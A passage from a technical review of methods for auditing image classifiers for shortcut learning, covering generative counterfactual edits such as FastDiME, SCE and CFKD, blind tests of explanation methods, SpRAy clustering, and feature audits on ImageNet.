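Either way, the result is a problem for methods that measure simplicity by code length. In these texture tasks, such methods would tend to remove the fine detail the networks needed and keep the smooth variation that the networks performed better without.

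### What a sufficient subset says about a classifier

Carter and colleagues call it *overinterpretation* when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing a person would recognise as relevant. They argue that this harms accuracy. The sufficient subsets of misclassified images were smaller than those of correctly classified ones, even though the networks were less confident about the misclassified images. They also trained networks with a random 20% of the pixels removed from each image. These networks needed larger subsets and were 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate on damaged images, but 1 to 3 points less accurate on undamaged ones. However, training with missing pixels could itself improve accuracy on damaged images, whether or not it reduces overinterpretation.

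The experiments show that a small subset of each image's pixels is sufficient for classification on these benchmarks. They don't show that the original classifier depends on that subset when it sees the whole image. Retraining can't show this, because the new network may learn a different rule. The new CIFAR-10 networks trained on selected pixels scored only 21% to 42% on full images, so they did not behave like the originals. Testing dependence would require changing the subset while keeping the rest of the image.

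A subset of pixels that people can't recognise may still be legitimate evidence. Fifty scattered pixels from a frog's back may look meaningless, but they still show the frog's colours. Zebra stripes are another example. Wang and colleagues treat reliance on stripes as a shortcut, partly because of a test of shape recognition in which they counted "zebra" as the correct label for pictures of horses. Their networks almost never gave that label. Most people would say the networks were right, since stripes are a large part of what distinguishes a zebra from a horse. More convincing evidence is their photograph of a person in zebra-print clothes, which the network labelled "zebra" with 99.84% confidence.

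## Changing the suspected feature with a generative model

Compression and pixel deletion can show that a feature is sufficient for the classifier's prediction, but testing whether the classifier depends on that feature requires changing it in an otherwise intact image. A generative model can make the change look realistic, for example by replacing a pacemaker with ordinary tissue.

Researchers use such edits in two ways. In a named-feature test, they choose a suspected feature, use the generative model to add or remove it, and measure how much the classifier's output changes. In a counterfactual search, a program looks for the smallest realistic edit that changes the classifier's decision, without being given a feature to test. A person then judges whether the edit changed a core feature or a shortcut.

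### Adding or removing a named feature

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) introduces FastDiME, a named-feature test. One example is a classifier that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. Many heart patients have a pacemaker, so the classifier could learn to rely on the device.

FastDiME needs a diffusion model trained on X-rays and a second classifier that recognises pacemakers. This second classifier guides the edit and is separate from the one under audit. Removing a pacemaker takes five steps:

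1. Add noise to the X-ray, but stop well before the noise hides the patient's anatomy.
2. Have the diffusion model predict the noise $\bar\epsilon$ in the current image $x_t$, and use the prediction to estimate the clean image,
$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\bar\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$
where $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is a lot.
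3. Calculate which changes to this estimate would make the pacemaker classifier less confident while keeping the image close to the original. Remove a little noise and shift the image in that direction.
4. From halfway through the process, compare the estimate with the original. Wherever the two are nearly the same, put the original back, so that only the area around the pacemaker can change.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.

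An earlier method, DiME, generated a complete clean image at every step instead of using the estimate in step 2. Editing 1,000 photographs of faces took DiME about 12 hours and FastDiME 46 minutes.

To check that the test measures reliance, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers that should rely on the shortcut to different degrees. They built three training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the images with the positive label had the shortcut. At 50%, the shortcut doesn't help predict the label. They then edited a balanced set of test images, removing the shortcut where it was present and adding it where it was absent. The table shows how much the classifier's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed on average in either direction.

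| Label | Shortcut | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Pacemaker | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung | Chest drain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Malignant skin lesion | Ruler markings | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Age | Smile | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

In every row, the change is larger for classifiers trained with a stronger link between shortcut and label. The test also needs no diagnoses for the new images, because it compares only the classifier's own outputs.

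The last column shows that edits change the output even when there was no shortcut to learn. For pacemakers, these changes mostly cancel out at 50%, where adding or removing one moved the average confidence by 0.02 or less. At 100%, removing one lowered the average by 0.40 and adding one raised it by 0.26. For smiles at 50%, adding one and removing one moved the average in the same direction, by 0.04 and 0.09. A response to smiling should go in opposite directions, so the edits probably also altered something else, such as skin texture. An auditor with no balanced version of the classifier for comparison could mistake a change of 0.14 for reliance.

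The rows aren't comparable with one another either. The chest drain classifier trained at 100% clearly relied on drains, since its AUC was 0.98 on similar images and 0.65 on the balanced set. Yet the edits changed its confidence by only 0.13, probably because they were weak. They changed the drain-recognising classifier's confidence by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.76 for pacemakers, so drains may have stayed partly visible in many images. A small change in the audited classifier's confidence is therefore reassuring only if the edit clearly succeeded.

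A mask like the one in step 4 can't help when the shortcut affects the whole image. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) tested such a case in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. Patients with a lot of fluid around the lung are more often X-rayed lying down, with the beam passing from front to back, so a classifier can use the direction of the view as a shortcut for detecting fluid. They trained ten classifiers on data with an increasingly strong link between the two, then used a generative model to redraw each X-ray from the other direction. This changed 11% of predictions when the training data had no link and 47% when the link was strongest. The classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 throughout, so it was little indication of how much they relied on the shortcut.

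Adding the redrawn X-rays to the training data also reduced the reliance. When the link was strongest, 59.3% of predictions changed after training without the extra images, and 11.5% changed after training with them.

### Searching for the smallest edit that changes the answer

A named-feature test can't find a shortcut that nobody suspects. A counterfactual search starts from the decision instead. If $f$ is positive for the classifier's current answer and negative for the alternative, the search looks for an edited image $\tilde{x}$ that solves

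$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \; d(x, \tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x}) < 0 \;\text{ and }\; \tilde{x} \in \mathcal{M}.$$

Here $d$ measures the size of the edit and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images, which a generative model represents.

Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, define a *true counterfactual* as an edit that changes the prediction by altering a core feature, and a *false counterfactual* as one that changes it by altering a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates both with a smile classifier. The true counterfactual changes the person's mouth into a smile, while the false one leaves the mouth unchanged and makes a watermark in the photograph more opaque. False counterfactuals are valuable to an auditor because they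 show that the classifierrelies on a shortcut.

A true counterfactual doesn't rule out a shortcut, because other edits may also change the classifier's answer. The search also prefers small edits, which may not involve the feature that matters most to the classifier. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, measured this on artificial images of a small square on a plain background. The label was the square's brightness, but the background's brightness was correlated with it, and the classifier learned to use the background. The researchers calculated how often the edits changed the background, relative to how often the background dominated the classifier's output. The ratio was 37% for a search method called ACE, 7% for FastDiME (which can also run as a search) and 0% for DiME, whose edits therefore gave no sign of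 the shortcut.

Just as compression favours features with short codes, a search for the smallest edit favours features that occupy few pixels.

Bender and colleagues designed the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) to avoid this. It trains a copy of the classifier whose output varies more smoothly and uses the copy to search for edits, so tiny irregularities in the original are less likely to trap the search. After finding an edit, it blocks that change and looks for a different one. On the square images, its ratio was 104%, which means it changed the background about as often as it should have. On photographs of blond people, it found two ways to change the classifier's answer, darkening the hair and changing how masculine or feminine the person looked. The second edit exposed gender as a shortcut. On tissue slides, however, SCE's ratio was only 65%, so it too can miss the dominant feature.

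### Using the judgements to retrain the classifier

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses false counterfactuals to correct the classifier. ("Clever Hans" is another term for shortcut learning, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's reactions.) In the paper's method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), SCE edits each training image until the classifier changes its answer. A teacher then decides whether the edit changed the core feature. If it didn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. For example, the training data for a smile classifier would gain pictures of serious people with a strong watermark, labelled "serious". The classifier is then trained again on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle can repeat.

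The main experiments used 1,000 images per dataset, except for the follicle data described below. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four combinations of label and shortcut.

| Core feature | Shortcut | Before | After CFKD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 | 94.5 | 78.6 |
| Smile | Opacity of a copyright tag | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 |
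| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7 | 79.1 | 77.5 |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Cell layers in a follicle | Size of the follicle | 65.9 | 83.9 | 79.8 |

The teacher in most of these experiments was an "oracle", a network trained on data without the artificial correlation. Bender and colleagues say that CFKD was at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect labels for the shortcut. But the oracle is also privileged information, and arguably more valuable, since anyone who had such a network could use it in place of the faulty classifier. The results show how well CFKD works with nearly perfect judgements, which people may not be able to provide.

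They compared teachers on the square images, with a weaker correlation and one round of retraining. The oracle worked best, but a person also improved the classifier, as did a program that checked edits against a map of the core feature. A teacher that judged at random reduced its accuracy to chance. This confirms that the judgements matter, though random judgements are a harsh control because they add many wrong labels. The person only had to see whether the square or the background had changed, which is much easier than judging an edited tissue slide would be.

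The follicle dataset is the most realistic case. A follicle is an egg cell in the ovary and the cells around it, and the task is to tell early follicles from growing ones by the layers of surrounding cells. Growing follicles are usually larger, and a rule based only on size would be right for 82% of the 1,507 images. The edits that changed the classifier's answer altered the follicle's size before CFKD and its inner cells afterwards. A heatmap could easily miss this shortcut, because it would highlight the follicle whether the classifier relied on its size or its layers.

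CFKD's results depend heavily on the search method. On the tissue slides, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 78.7% with SCE, but stayed at 55.3% with ACE and fell to 50.8% with FastDiME and 48.4% with DiME. Results for the same method can also vary between studies. FastDiME's edits raised accuracy on the square images from 51.1% to 88.1% in this paper, but in the earlier SCE paper the same kind of retraining with FastDiME made the classifier slightly worse.

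Hackstein and Bender applied CFKD to datasets with a rare class, where shortcuts can arise by chance. If an irrelevant feature is present in half of all images, the probability that it is the same in all $n$ examples of the rare class is $2^{1-n}$. With ten examples this is about 0.2%, but an image has so many features that a few will probably be the same in all ten. With 100 examples of the rare class and ten times as many of the other, CFKD raised the F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) from 77.6% to 89.6% for smiles and from 87.8% to 92.0% for cancer. These experiments also used an oracle. With 200 rare examples and thirty times as many others, CFKD did not improve the score for cancer.

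### Edits that follow the classifier and edits that avoid shortcuts

Many search methods use a separate network to encode the image before editing it, so the edits may reflect that network's features more than the classifier's. Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, work in the classifier's own feature space. The last layer of a typical classifier compares classes with a linear rule, so the boundary between two classes is a flat surface $w^\top z + b = 0$, where $z$ is the list of features. Their method, Mirror-CFE, moves the features straight towards the boundary and out the other side:

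$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{w^\top z + b}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

At $k = 0.5$ the features lie on the boundary, and at $k = 1$ they are reflected across it. A decoder turns each point into a picture, which gives a smooth sequence from, say, a 4 to a 9.

Mirror-CFE takes the direction of the edit from the classifier itself, but it still needs a decoder to produce the edited image. It also uses a heatmap to limit which parts of the image can change, so it could leave a shortcut unchanged if the heatmap misses it. Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on digits, garments, blood cells and slightly open mouths. These tests had no planted shortcut, so they don't show whether the method would reveal one.

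*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a different aim. Its method, CECAS, tries to separate the classifier's features that cause the label from spurious ones, and penalises edits that change the spurious ones. CECAS produces better-looking images than ACE, and its edits change the classifier's answer more often (97.9% compared with 77.5% on one set of smile photographs).

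Holding features fixed, as CECAS does, can be the wrong choice for an audit. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may use those features. When ACE edited photographs of young women to make a classifier answer "old", it sometimes put dark patches on their chins, which Qiao and colleagues attribute to a correlation between beards and age. They treat the patches as an error to remove, but an auditor would want to see them if the classifier's answer depends on them. *DeCoDEx* (2024) involves the same trade-off because it uses a detector to steer edits of medical images away from a known shortcut.

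CECAS can still be informative if the auditor varies the penalty. As Qiao and colleagues raised it, fewer edits changed the classifier's answer, and they conclude that many of the earlier successful edits had relied on shortcuts. The size of that drop could roughly measure the classifier's reliance on shortcuts, but only if CECAS has divided the features correctly. Lin and colleagues proved that the training data alone isn't enough to identify which features are spurious.

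### What the generator has to get right

Both kinds of test assume that the generative model can change one feature without changing others that usually occur with it. But a model trained on real images learns which features occur together. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a generator that adds grey hair when it makes a young person old, because the two go together in its training data. If a hair-colour classifier then changes its answer, it may have responded only to the hair, as it should. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (2024) proves more generally that ordinary images don't determine what an edited image should look like, even with a correct diagram of which features cause which.

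The generator is most likely to change other features along with the suspected one when it has learned from the same biased data as the classifier. Suppose nearly every pacemaker in the data belongs to a patient with an enlarged heart. A generator asked to remove the pacemaker might shrink the heart too. A classifier that detects enlarged hearts would then be right to become less confident, but the test would wrongly attribute the change to the missing pacemaker.

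Weng and colleagues use two controls to keep the edit from changing more than the pacemaker. They train the pacemaker-recognising classifier only on patients who have the disease, so that it can't learn to treat the disease as a sign of a pacemaker, and they use a mask to limit where the edit can change the image. Neither control is complete, because disease severity can still differ between patients with and without a pacemaker, and a mask that covers the pacemaker may also cover part of the heart. Weng and colleagues also show face edits that changed more than the smile.

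Xing and colleagues test the generator by requesting an edit that changes nothing and measuring how far the result is from the original. They also make an edit and reverse it, which should restore the original. Finally, they use separate classifiers to check whether the intended feature changed and the others stayed the same. After changes of view, these classifiers detected the new view in 99.6% of images and the patient's original sex in 94.8%, but the original fluid status in only 72.6%. Some of that gap may come from the checking classifier's own mistakes, but redrawing the view seems to have altered the signs of fluid in many images. That would help explain why 11% of predictions changed even for a classifier trained without the shortcut. The increase from 11% to 47% is therefore better evidence of shortcut reliance than the 47% alone.

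These checks cover only features that someone has labelled. Xing and colleagues also assume that no unrecorded factor affects both the features and the image. They say this assumption is probably false for real data and can't be tested with observational data.

### Shortcuts that the generator cannot draw

A search without a model of realistic images tends to find *adversarial* edits, which are too faint to see and exploit quirks of one network. SCE avoids most of these by passing its edits through a diffusion model, which suppresses changes that don't look like part of a real image. On the square images, 96.1% of SCE's successful edits also changed the answer of a newly trained copy of the classifier, compared with 41.4% when Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model.

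The same filter could hide a real shortcut. The earlier discussion of simplicity gave the example of a faint pattern of static added to every image of one class. A diffusion model may treat this static as noise and remove it, so the search would never add it. The search would then either fail or change a visible feature instead, and the auditor would see only that feature. A shortcut that looks unnatural, such as a few oddly coloured pixels in one corner, could be removed in the same way if it is rare in the generator's training data.

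The controls for adversarial edits don't fully solve this. Chowdhury and colleagues blur each edited image and check whether the classifier still gives the new answer. Blurring would also destroy the static, so a real shortcut would be mistaken for an adversarial edit. The test can also miss adversarial edits. On the blood cells, 99% of Mirror-CFE's smallest successful edits passed it, yet Chowdhury and colleagues describe the example they show as adversarial. Bender and colleagues' test with a copy of the classifier is more suitable, because a copy trained on the same images might also learn to use the static. But it can only assess edits that the generator has produced.

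The planted and known shortcuts in these studies were all visible, such as pacemakers, copyright tags, backgrounds and differences in staining between hospitals. An easy check for invisible ones would be to run each image through the generator without requesting any change and compare the audited classifier's predictions before and after. If the predictions differ but the two images look the same to a person, the classifier may depend on something that the generator removes. Xing and colleagues already generate such images, but they score them by how similar they look, which would miss invisible static.

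### One photograph, several methods

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cow in a meadow as "cow". It might use only the grass, or it might give that label whenever it detects either a cow or grass. The table shows what each method would ideally return.

| Method | Uses only the grass | A cow or grass is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck attribution | Marks the meadow | Marks whichever takes fewer bits |
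| Simplified image | A patch of green | A patch of green or the cow, whichever has the shorter code |
| Backward selection | Scattered pixels from the meadow | Scattered pixels from the cow, the meadow or both |
| Replace the meadow with a beach | The answer changes | The answer stays "cow" |
| Replace the cow with a horse | The answer stays "cow" | The answer stays "cow" |
| Smallest edit that changes the answer | Changes the meadow | Changes both the cow and the meadow |

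The compression methods find only information that is sufficient for the prediction, so they can return the same patch of green for both classifiers. Chroma-VAE's partial reconstructions wouldn't distinguish the classifiers either, because the reconstructions show what its own encoder has stored.

Replacing the meadow with a beach does separate them, because it tests whether the grass is necessary. But if the answer stays "cow", the auditor can't conclude that the classifier ignores grass, because a classifier that uses only the cow and one that also uses the grass could both give that answer. Replacing the cow with a horse distinguishes the two, since a classifier that uses only the cow would stop answering "cow". Adding and removing the shortcut, as FastDiME does with pacemakers, covers both possibilities.

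The smallest edit is a false counterfactual for the classifier that uses only the grass. For the other classifier, the edit changes both a core feature and a shortcut, so it fits neither definition. A person might also dismiss the altered meadow as a side effect. The beach edit can fail too, because a generator trained on few images of cows on sand might distort the animal while drawing the beach, which could change either classifier's answer.

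## Finding shortcuts that are not known in advance

Replacing a meadow with a beach in an image is a useful test only if someone already suspects that the classifier relies on the meadow. An auditor who receives a finished classifier often doesn't suspect any particular shortcut. To find out whether a method helps in that situation, experimenters have to plant a shortcut and give the method to people who don't know what the shortcut is.

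### A blind test of explanation methods

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a test of this kind in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays, or recognise ten dog breeds. In the training data, they marked one class with a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background.

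The experimenters then checked that each network had learned the signal by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of these images moved to the marked class. In the comparison networks, less than 10% moved for every signal and every class. The experimenters therefore knew whether each network relied on the signal before they looked at any explanation.

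The explanations were of three types:

- Heatmaps from four methods based on gradients, including integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.
- TCAV, which measures how strongly the score for a class responds to a concept. The user defines the concept by supplying example images of it.
- Influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on the network's loss for a given test image.

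Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives some of their results for bone age.

| Heatmaps compared | Tag, plain gradient | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, plain gradient | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying network and the correct answer, images with the signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
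| Relying and normal network, images without the signal | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| Relying and normal network, images with the signal | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

A correct heatmap in the top row highlights only the signal. The methods came fairly close to this for the tag but not for the blur. Even for the tag, the user must pick an image that contains it and ask for the heatmap of the marked class.

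The bottom row points to false alarms. If a normal network's heatmap looks like that of a network that relies on the tag, a user could wrongly conclude that the normal network relies on it too. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal networks' heatmaps with one that marks only the tag. With the plain gradient, the similarity for bone age was 0.56, not far below the 0.65 for networks that did rely on the tag. For dog breeds, the similarity was slightly higher for normal networks (0.76) than for those that relied on the tag (0.71).

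The middle row represents an auditor who has only ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps give such an auditor no clear warning. But a similarity of 0.37 is weak by the paper's scale, so the two networks' heatmaps did differ. Two normal networks trained from different random starts might differ just as much, and without that comparison we can't tell whether 0.37 is a warning sign.

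When the user tested for each signal, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When the user tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the results for networks that relied on a signal and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. Influence functions placed more training images containing the signal near the top of the ranking when a network relied on it, but again only if the test image also contained the signal.

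One existing method, ACE (not the counterfactual search of the same name), searches for concepts automatically. It cuts images into segments and tests each kind of segment as a concept. But the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told only some participants about possible spurious signals. A control group saw the classifier's predictions without explanations. The table gives the median answers.

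| Explanation | Not told, normal network | Not told, relying network | Told, normal network | Told, relying network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who knew about the signals and used TCAV rated the faulty network unfavorably. Those who didn't know about the signals gave it a 3, the middle of the scale, whether they used a heatmap or TCAV. This was one point below their rating of the normal network, so the explanations may have made them a little more cautious, but a 3 would not have stopped anyone from using the classifier. About half of the participants had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so specialists might do better.

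The information people need may still be present in the explanations. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human user with a trained detector. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained the detector on explanations from 140 of these networks and tested it on explanations from the other 60.

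If the detector were ideal, its average loss in bits would be

$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS},$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of the two sets of networks. It is 0 if the two sets of explanations have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Real detectors fell short of this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, with 50% as the level of guessing.

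Using heatmaps, the detector was right 72% to 83% of the time on a dataset of flat shapes and 99% to 100% on one of three-dimensional shapes. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time even for images that had no signal and belonged to an unmarked class, although people see nothing suspicious in those heatmaps.

Cardozo and colleagues also showed why the similarity scores need a baseline. On a simple task, artificial heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for similarity to the correct answer, while perfect heatmaps scored 1.000. On the team's own measure, the noise scored about 51%.

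The detector was trained on many networks labelled by whether they relied on the same shortcut, and an auditor would not have such examples. The networks that relied on the shortcut and the normal ones were also trained on different versions of the data, so the detector may have recognised some other effect of the altered images. Still, the result shows that explanations can differ systematically between two networks without a person being able to tell.

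### How compression methods might do in a blind test

Neither of these studies included a compression method, and the SimpleBits, Chroma-VAE and CartoonX papers include no experiment in which people had to find a shortcut they had not been told about. The closest evidence is the candidate shortcuts that Schirrmeister and colleagues picked out of simplified CIFAR-10 images, but nobody planted those, so there is no correct answer to check them against.

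A blind test could reuse the signals of Adebayo and colleagues. Of these, the tag should be the easiest for compression methods to reveal. If the tag is enough to identify the class, a method that keeps only sufficient information can remove almost everything else, leaving a tag on an empty X-ray, which would be hard to overlook. The user would still have to choose an X-ray with a tag.

A blurred background would probably be much harder to detect, because methods that minimise code length smooth the image anyway and the blur would look like a normal effect of the method. The evidence might show up in the other classes instead. If a network associates blur with pugs, a post-hoc method that has to preserve the answer "beagle" can't blur a beagle's background too much, so it would have to use bits to keep the grass sharp. A viewer would then see detailed grass behind the beagle and suspect that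 the network relies on the grass, when it was responding to the sharpness.

The test would also need simplified images from normal networks. Without them, a viewer who reports something odd in every set of images would appear to find every shortcut.

### Sorting heatmaps into strategies

Looking at explanation heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a shortcut may appear in only a few images. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) sorts the heatmaps of a whole dataset into groups, so a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of images.

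SpRAy starts with layer-wise relevance propagation, a heatmap method that passes the network's output back through its layers. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a score. SpRAy then measures the similarity of two heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$, for example by

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

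where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A clustering algorithm uses these similarities to group the heatmaps. In a simple example, half of the handwritten zeros were red and all other digits were white. The heatmaps for zeros formed two clusters, one for zeros the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

A person still has to interpret each cluster, but can then label all its images at once. The clustering can also use scores from a deeper layer, which helps when two features, such as colour and shape, occupy the same pixels.

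*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, by Delzer and Bender, tested whether SpRAy's labels are good enough to repair a classifier. It compared five correction methods, four of which require labels identifying the images that contain the shortcut.

| Method | What it does | Needs shortcut labels |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Trains to reduce the loss of the worst group | Yes |
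| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on a small balanced set | Yes |
| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction from the network's features | Yes |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | Yes |
| CFKD | Adds counterfactual images to the training data | No, but needs a teacher to judge the edits |

P-ClArC shows how such a repair works. It estimates a direction $v$ of length 1 along which the features change when the shortcut is present. It then replaces the features $a$ of every image with

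$$a' = (I - vv^\top)\,a + vv^\top z,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $z$ is the average for images without the shortcut. Every image then has the same value along $v$, so later layers can't use it to tell the classes apart. This works well only if the core feature lies in a different direction. If the two overlap, the repair removes part of the core feature as well.

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the conditions difficult. They used few images and a very strong link between shortcut and label, and they kept that link in the validation data used to choose each method's settings. The datasets, some artificial and some real, included squares on plain backgrounds and celebrity faces with a watermark. Each dataset had two versions, one where the shortcut was distributed symmetrically between the classes and one where it was not. Delzer and Bender ran the methods that need shortcut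 labels with both the true labels and labels from SpRAy.

The methods based on explanations (CFKD and the two versions of ClArC) generally did better than Group DRO and deep feature reweighting, and CFKD improved the classifiers most consistently. SpRAy had trouble with complex features and very small groups. Small groups are difficult because when nearly every image contains the shortcut, only a handful of heatmaps can show what the network does without it, and they may not form their own cluster.

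Small groups also made it hard to choose a method's settings. If only five validation images break the link between the shortcut and the label, each one accounts for 20 percentage points of that group's accuracy, so the settings that score best may do so by chance. Many earlier evaluations avoided this problem by using validation data with plenty of such images, which an auditor who doesn't know the shortcut cannot collect.

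The study isn't independent evidence for CFKD, because Delzer and Bender also worked on the paper that reported CFKD's main results.

### Auditing ImageNet classifiers for features that trigger a class

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2023) screened all 1,000 ImageNet classes for shortcuts that nobody had planted. They looked for what they call *harmful* features, which alone make a network predict a class when no object of that class is in the picture. One example is a bird feeder that a network labels "hummingbird".

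Their method begins with the last layer of a ResNet-50. For class $k$, they multiply each of the layer's 2,048 features by its weight for the class, which gives a list $\psi_k(x)$ for image $x$. Principal component analysis then finds the directions $v_l$ in which this list varies across the training images of the class. The class score becomes a sum of contributions,

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}, \qquad \alpha_l(x) = \langle \mathbf{1}, v_l\rangle\,\langle \psi_k(x) - \bar\psi_k,\, v_l\rangle,$$

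where $\bar\psi_k$ is the average list for the class, $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones, and the angle brackets denote a sum of products. A direction often corresponds to a particular kind of training image. For hummingbirds, one direction picked out photographs with a feeder, which is fully visible in about 15% of the training images.

For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, the method starts from a plain grey picture and changes it, within a fixed limit, to make $\alpha_l$ as large as possible. It keeps the ten resulting pictures that the network most confidently assigns to the class. The network has to be *adversarially robust* (trained to resist small malicious changes to its input), because with an ordinary network the pictures would be meaningless noise.

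Like simplified images, these pictures contain little except what the network responds to. But SimpleBits removes information from a photograph, which usually shows both the hummingbird and the feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues start without a photograph and can produce a picture of a feeder with no bird. Their limit also applies to how much the pixels change, which has no direct connection to code length.

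A researcher looked at each generated picture next to the five training images with the largest $\alpha_l$ and their heatmaps. A direction counted as spurious if the picture mostly showed something other than the class object, the training images consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly avoided the object. This took only about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 features in 230 classes remained.

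To confirm that a classifier relies on a feature, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contain the feature but not the object. They ranked nine million photographs from the OpenImages collection by $\alpha_l$ and inspected the top of the list. They found feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars and eucalyptus without koalas, and four different networks assigned these photographs to the missing object's class. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the networks still classified those photographs as "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a class for bees.

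This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because the network gives the wrong answer on an unaltered photograph, which avoids the artefacts of masking and editing. It also shows that features found with one robust network affect ordinary ones. However, it shows only that a feeder is enough to produce the label "hummingbird", not that the network needs the feeder when a hummingbird is also in the picture. Other content can matter too, and many of the photographs retrieved for "hummingbird" showed red flowers instead of feeders.

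For each of 100 of the features, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs that show only the feature, to make a dataset called Spurious ImageNet. They scored networks by AUC, which here is the chance that a network gives the class a higher probability on a photograph of the class than on a photograph with only the feature. A perfect network would score 1. The robust ResNet-50 scored 0.630, a vision transformer trained on the same 1,000 classes scored 0.850, and a version first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k scored 0.917. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for some of the shortcuts, such as bird feeders, which probably helps.

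Each photograph had to mislead at least two of four chosen networks, including the robust ResNet-50, so the scores exaggerate how often feeders in general cause mistakes, especially for those four networks. The scores are more useful for comparing other networks with one another.

Neuhaus and colleagues also tried to repair the network by subtracting the positive contributions of the spurious directions from the class score. The robust network's AUC rose from 0.630 to 0.763, and its ordinary accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 56.8%. This supports the claim that the directions carry the shortcuts. But the search can find only features that a person recognises in a generated picture.

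### Removing one piece of the image at a time

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes each one as a *token*. Unlike a convolutional network, it can run with some of the tokens missing, so nothing has to be put in their place. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) use this in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* to look for shortcuts in trained networks.

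An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 196 tokens. The method removes each token in turn and records how much the confidence in the correct class falls. It then compares the tokens inside the box that people have drawn around the object with those outside it. The main score is

$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest fall from removing a token outside the box}}{\text{largest fall from removing a token inside the box}}.$$

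If the largest drop in confidence is 0.06 from removing a background token and 0.03 from removing an object token, the score is 2. Kang and colleagues interpret values above 1 as a sign of a spurious correlation. A second score, A-TSI, uses the average drops instead of the largest.

The method needs no new labels on ImageNet, where the boxes already exist. Kang and colleagues tested three transformers with the same architecture, one trained with ordinary supervision and the others with DINO and MAE, two methods for training on images without labels. On 26,317 images that all three classified correctly, the average M-TSI was 0.64 for the supervised network, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. On images that at least one network got wrong, the averages were higher, at 0.94, 0.83 and 0.84, respectively.

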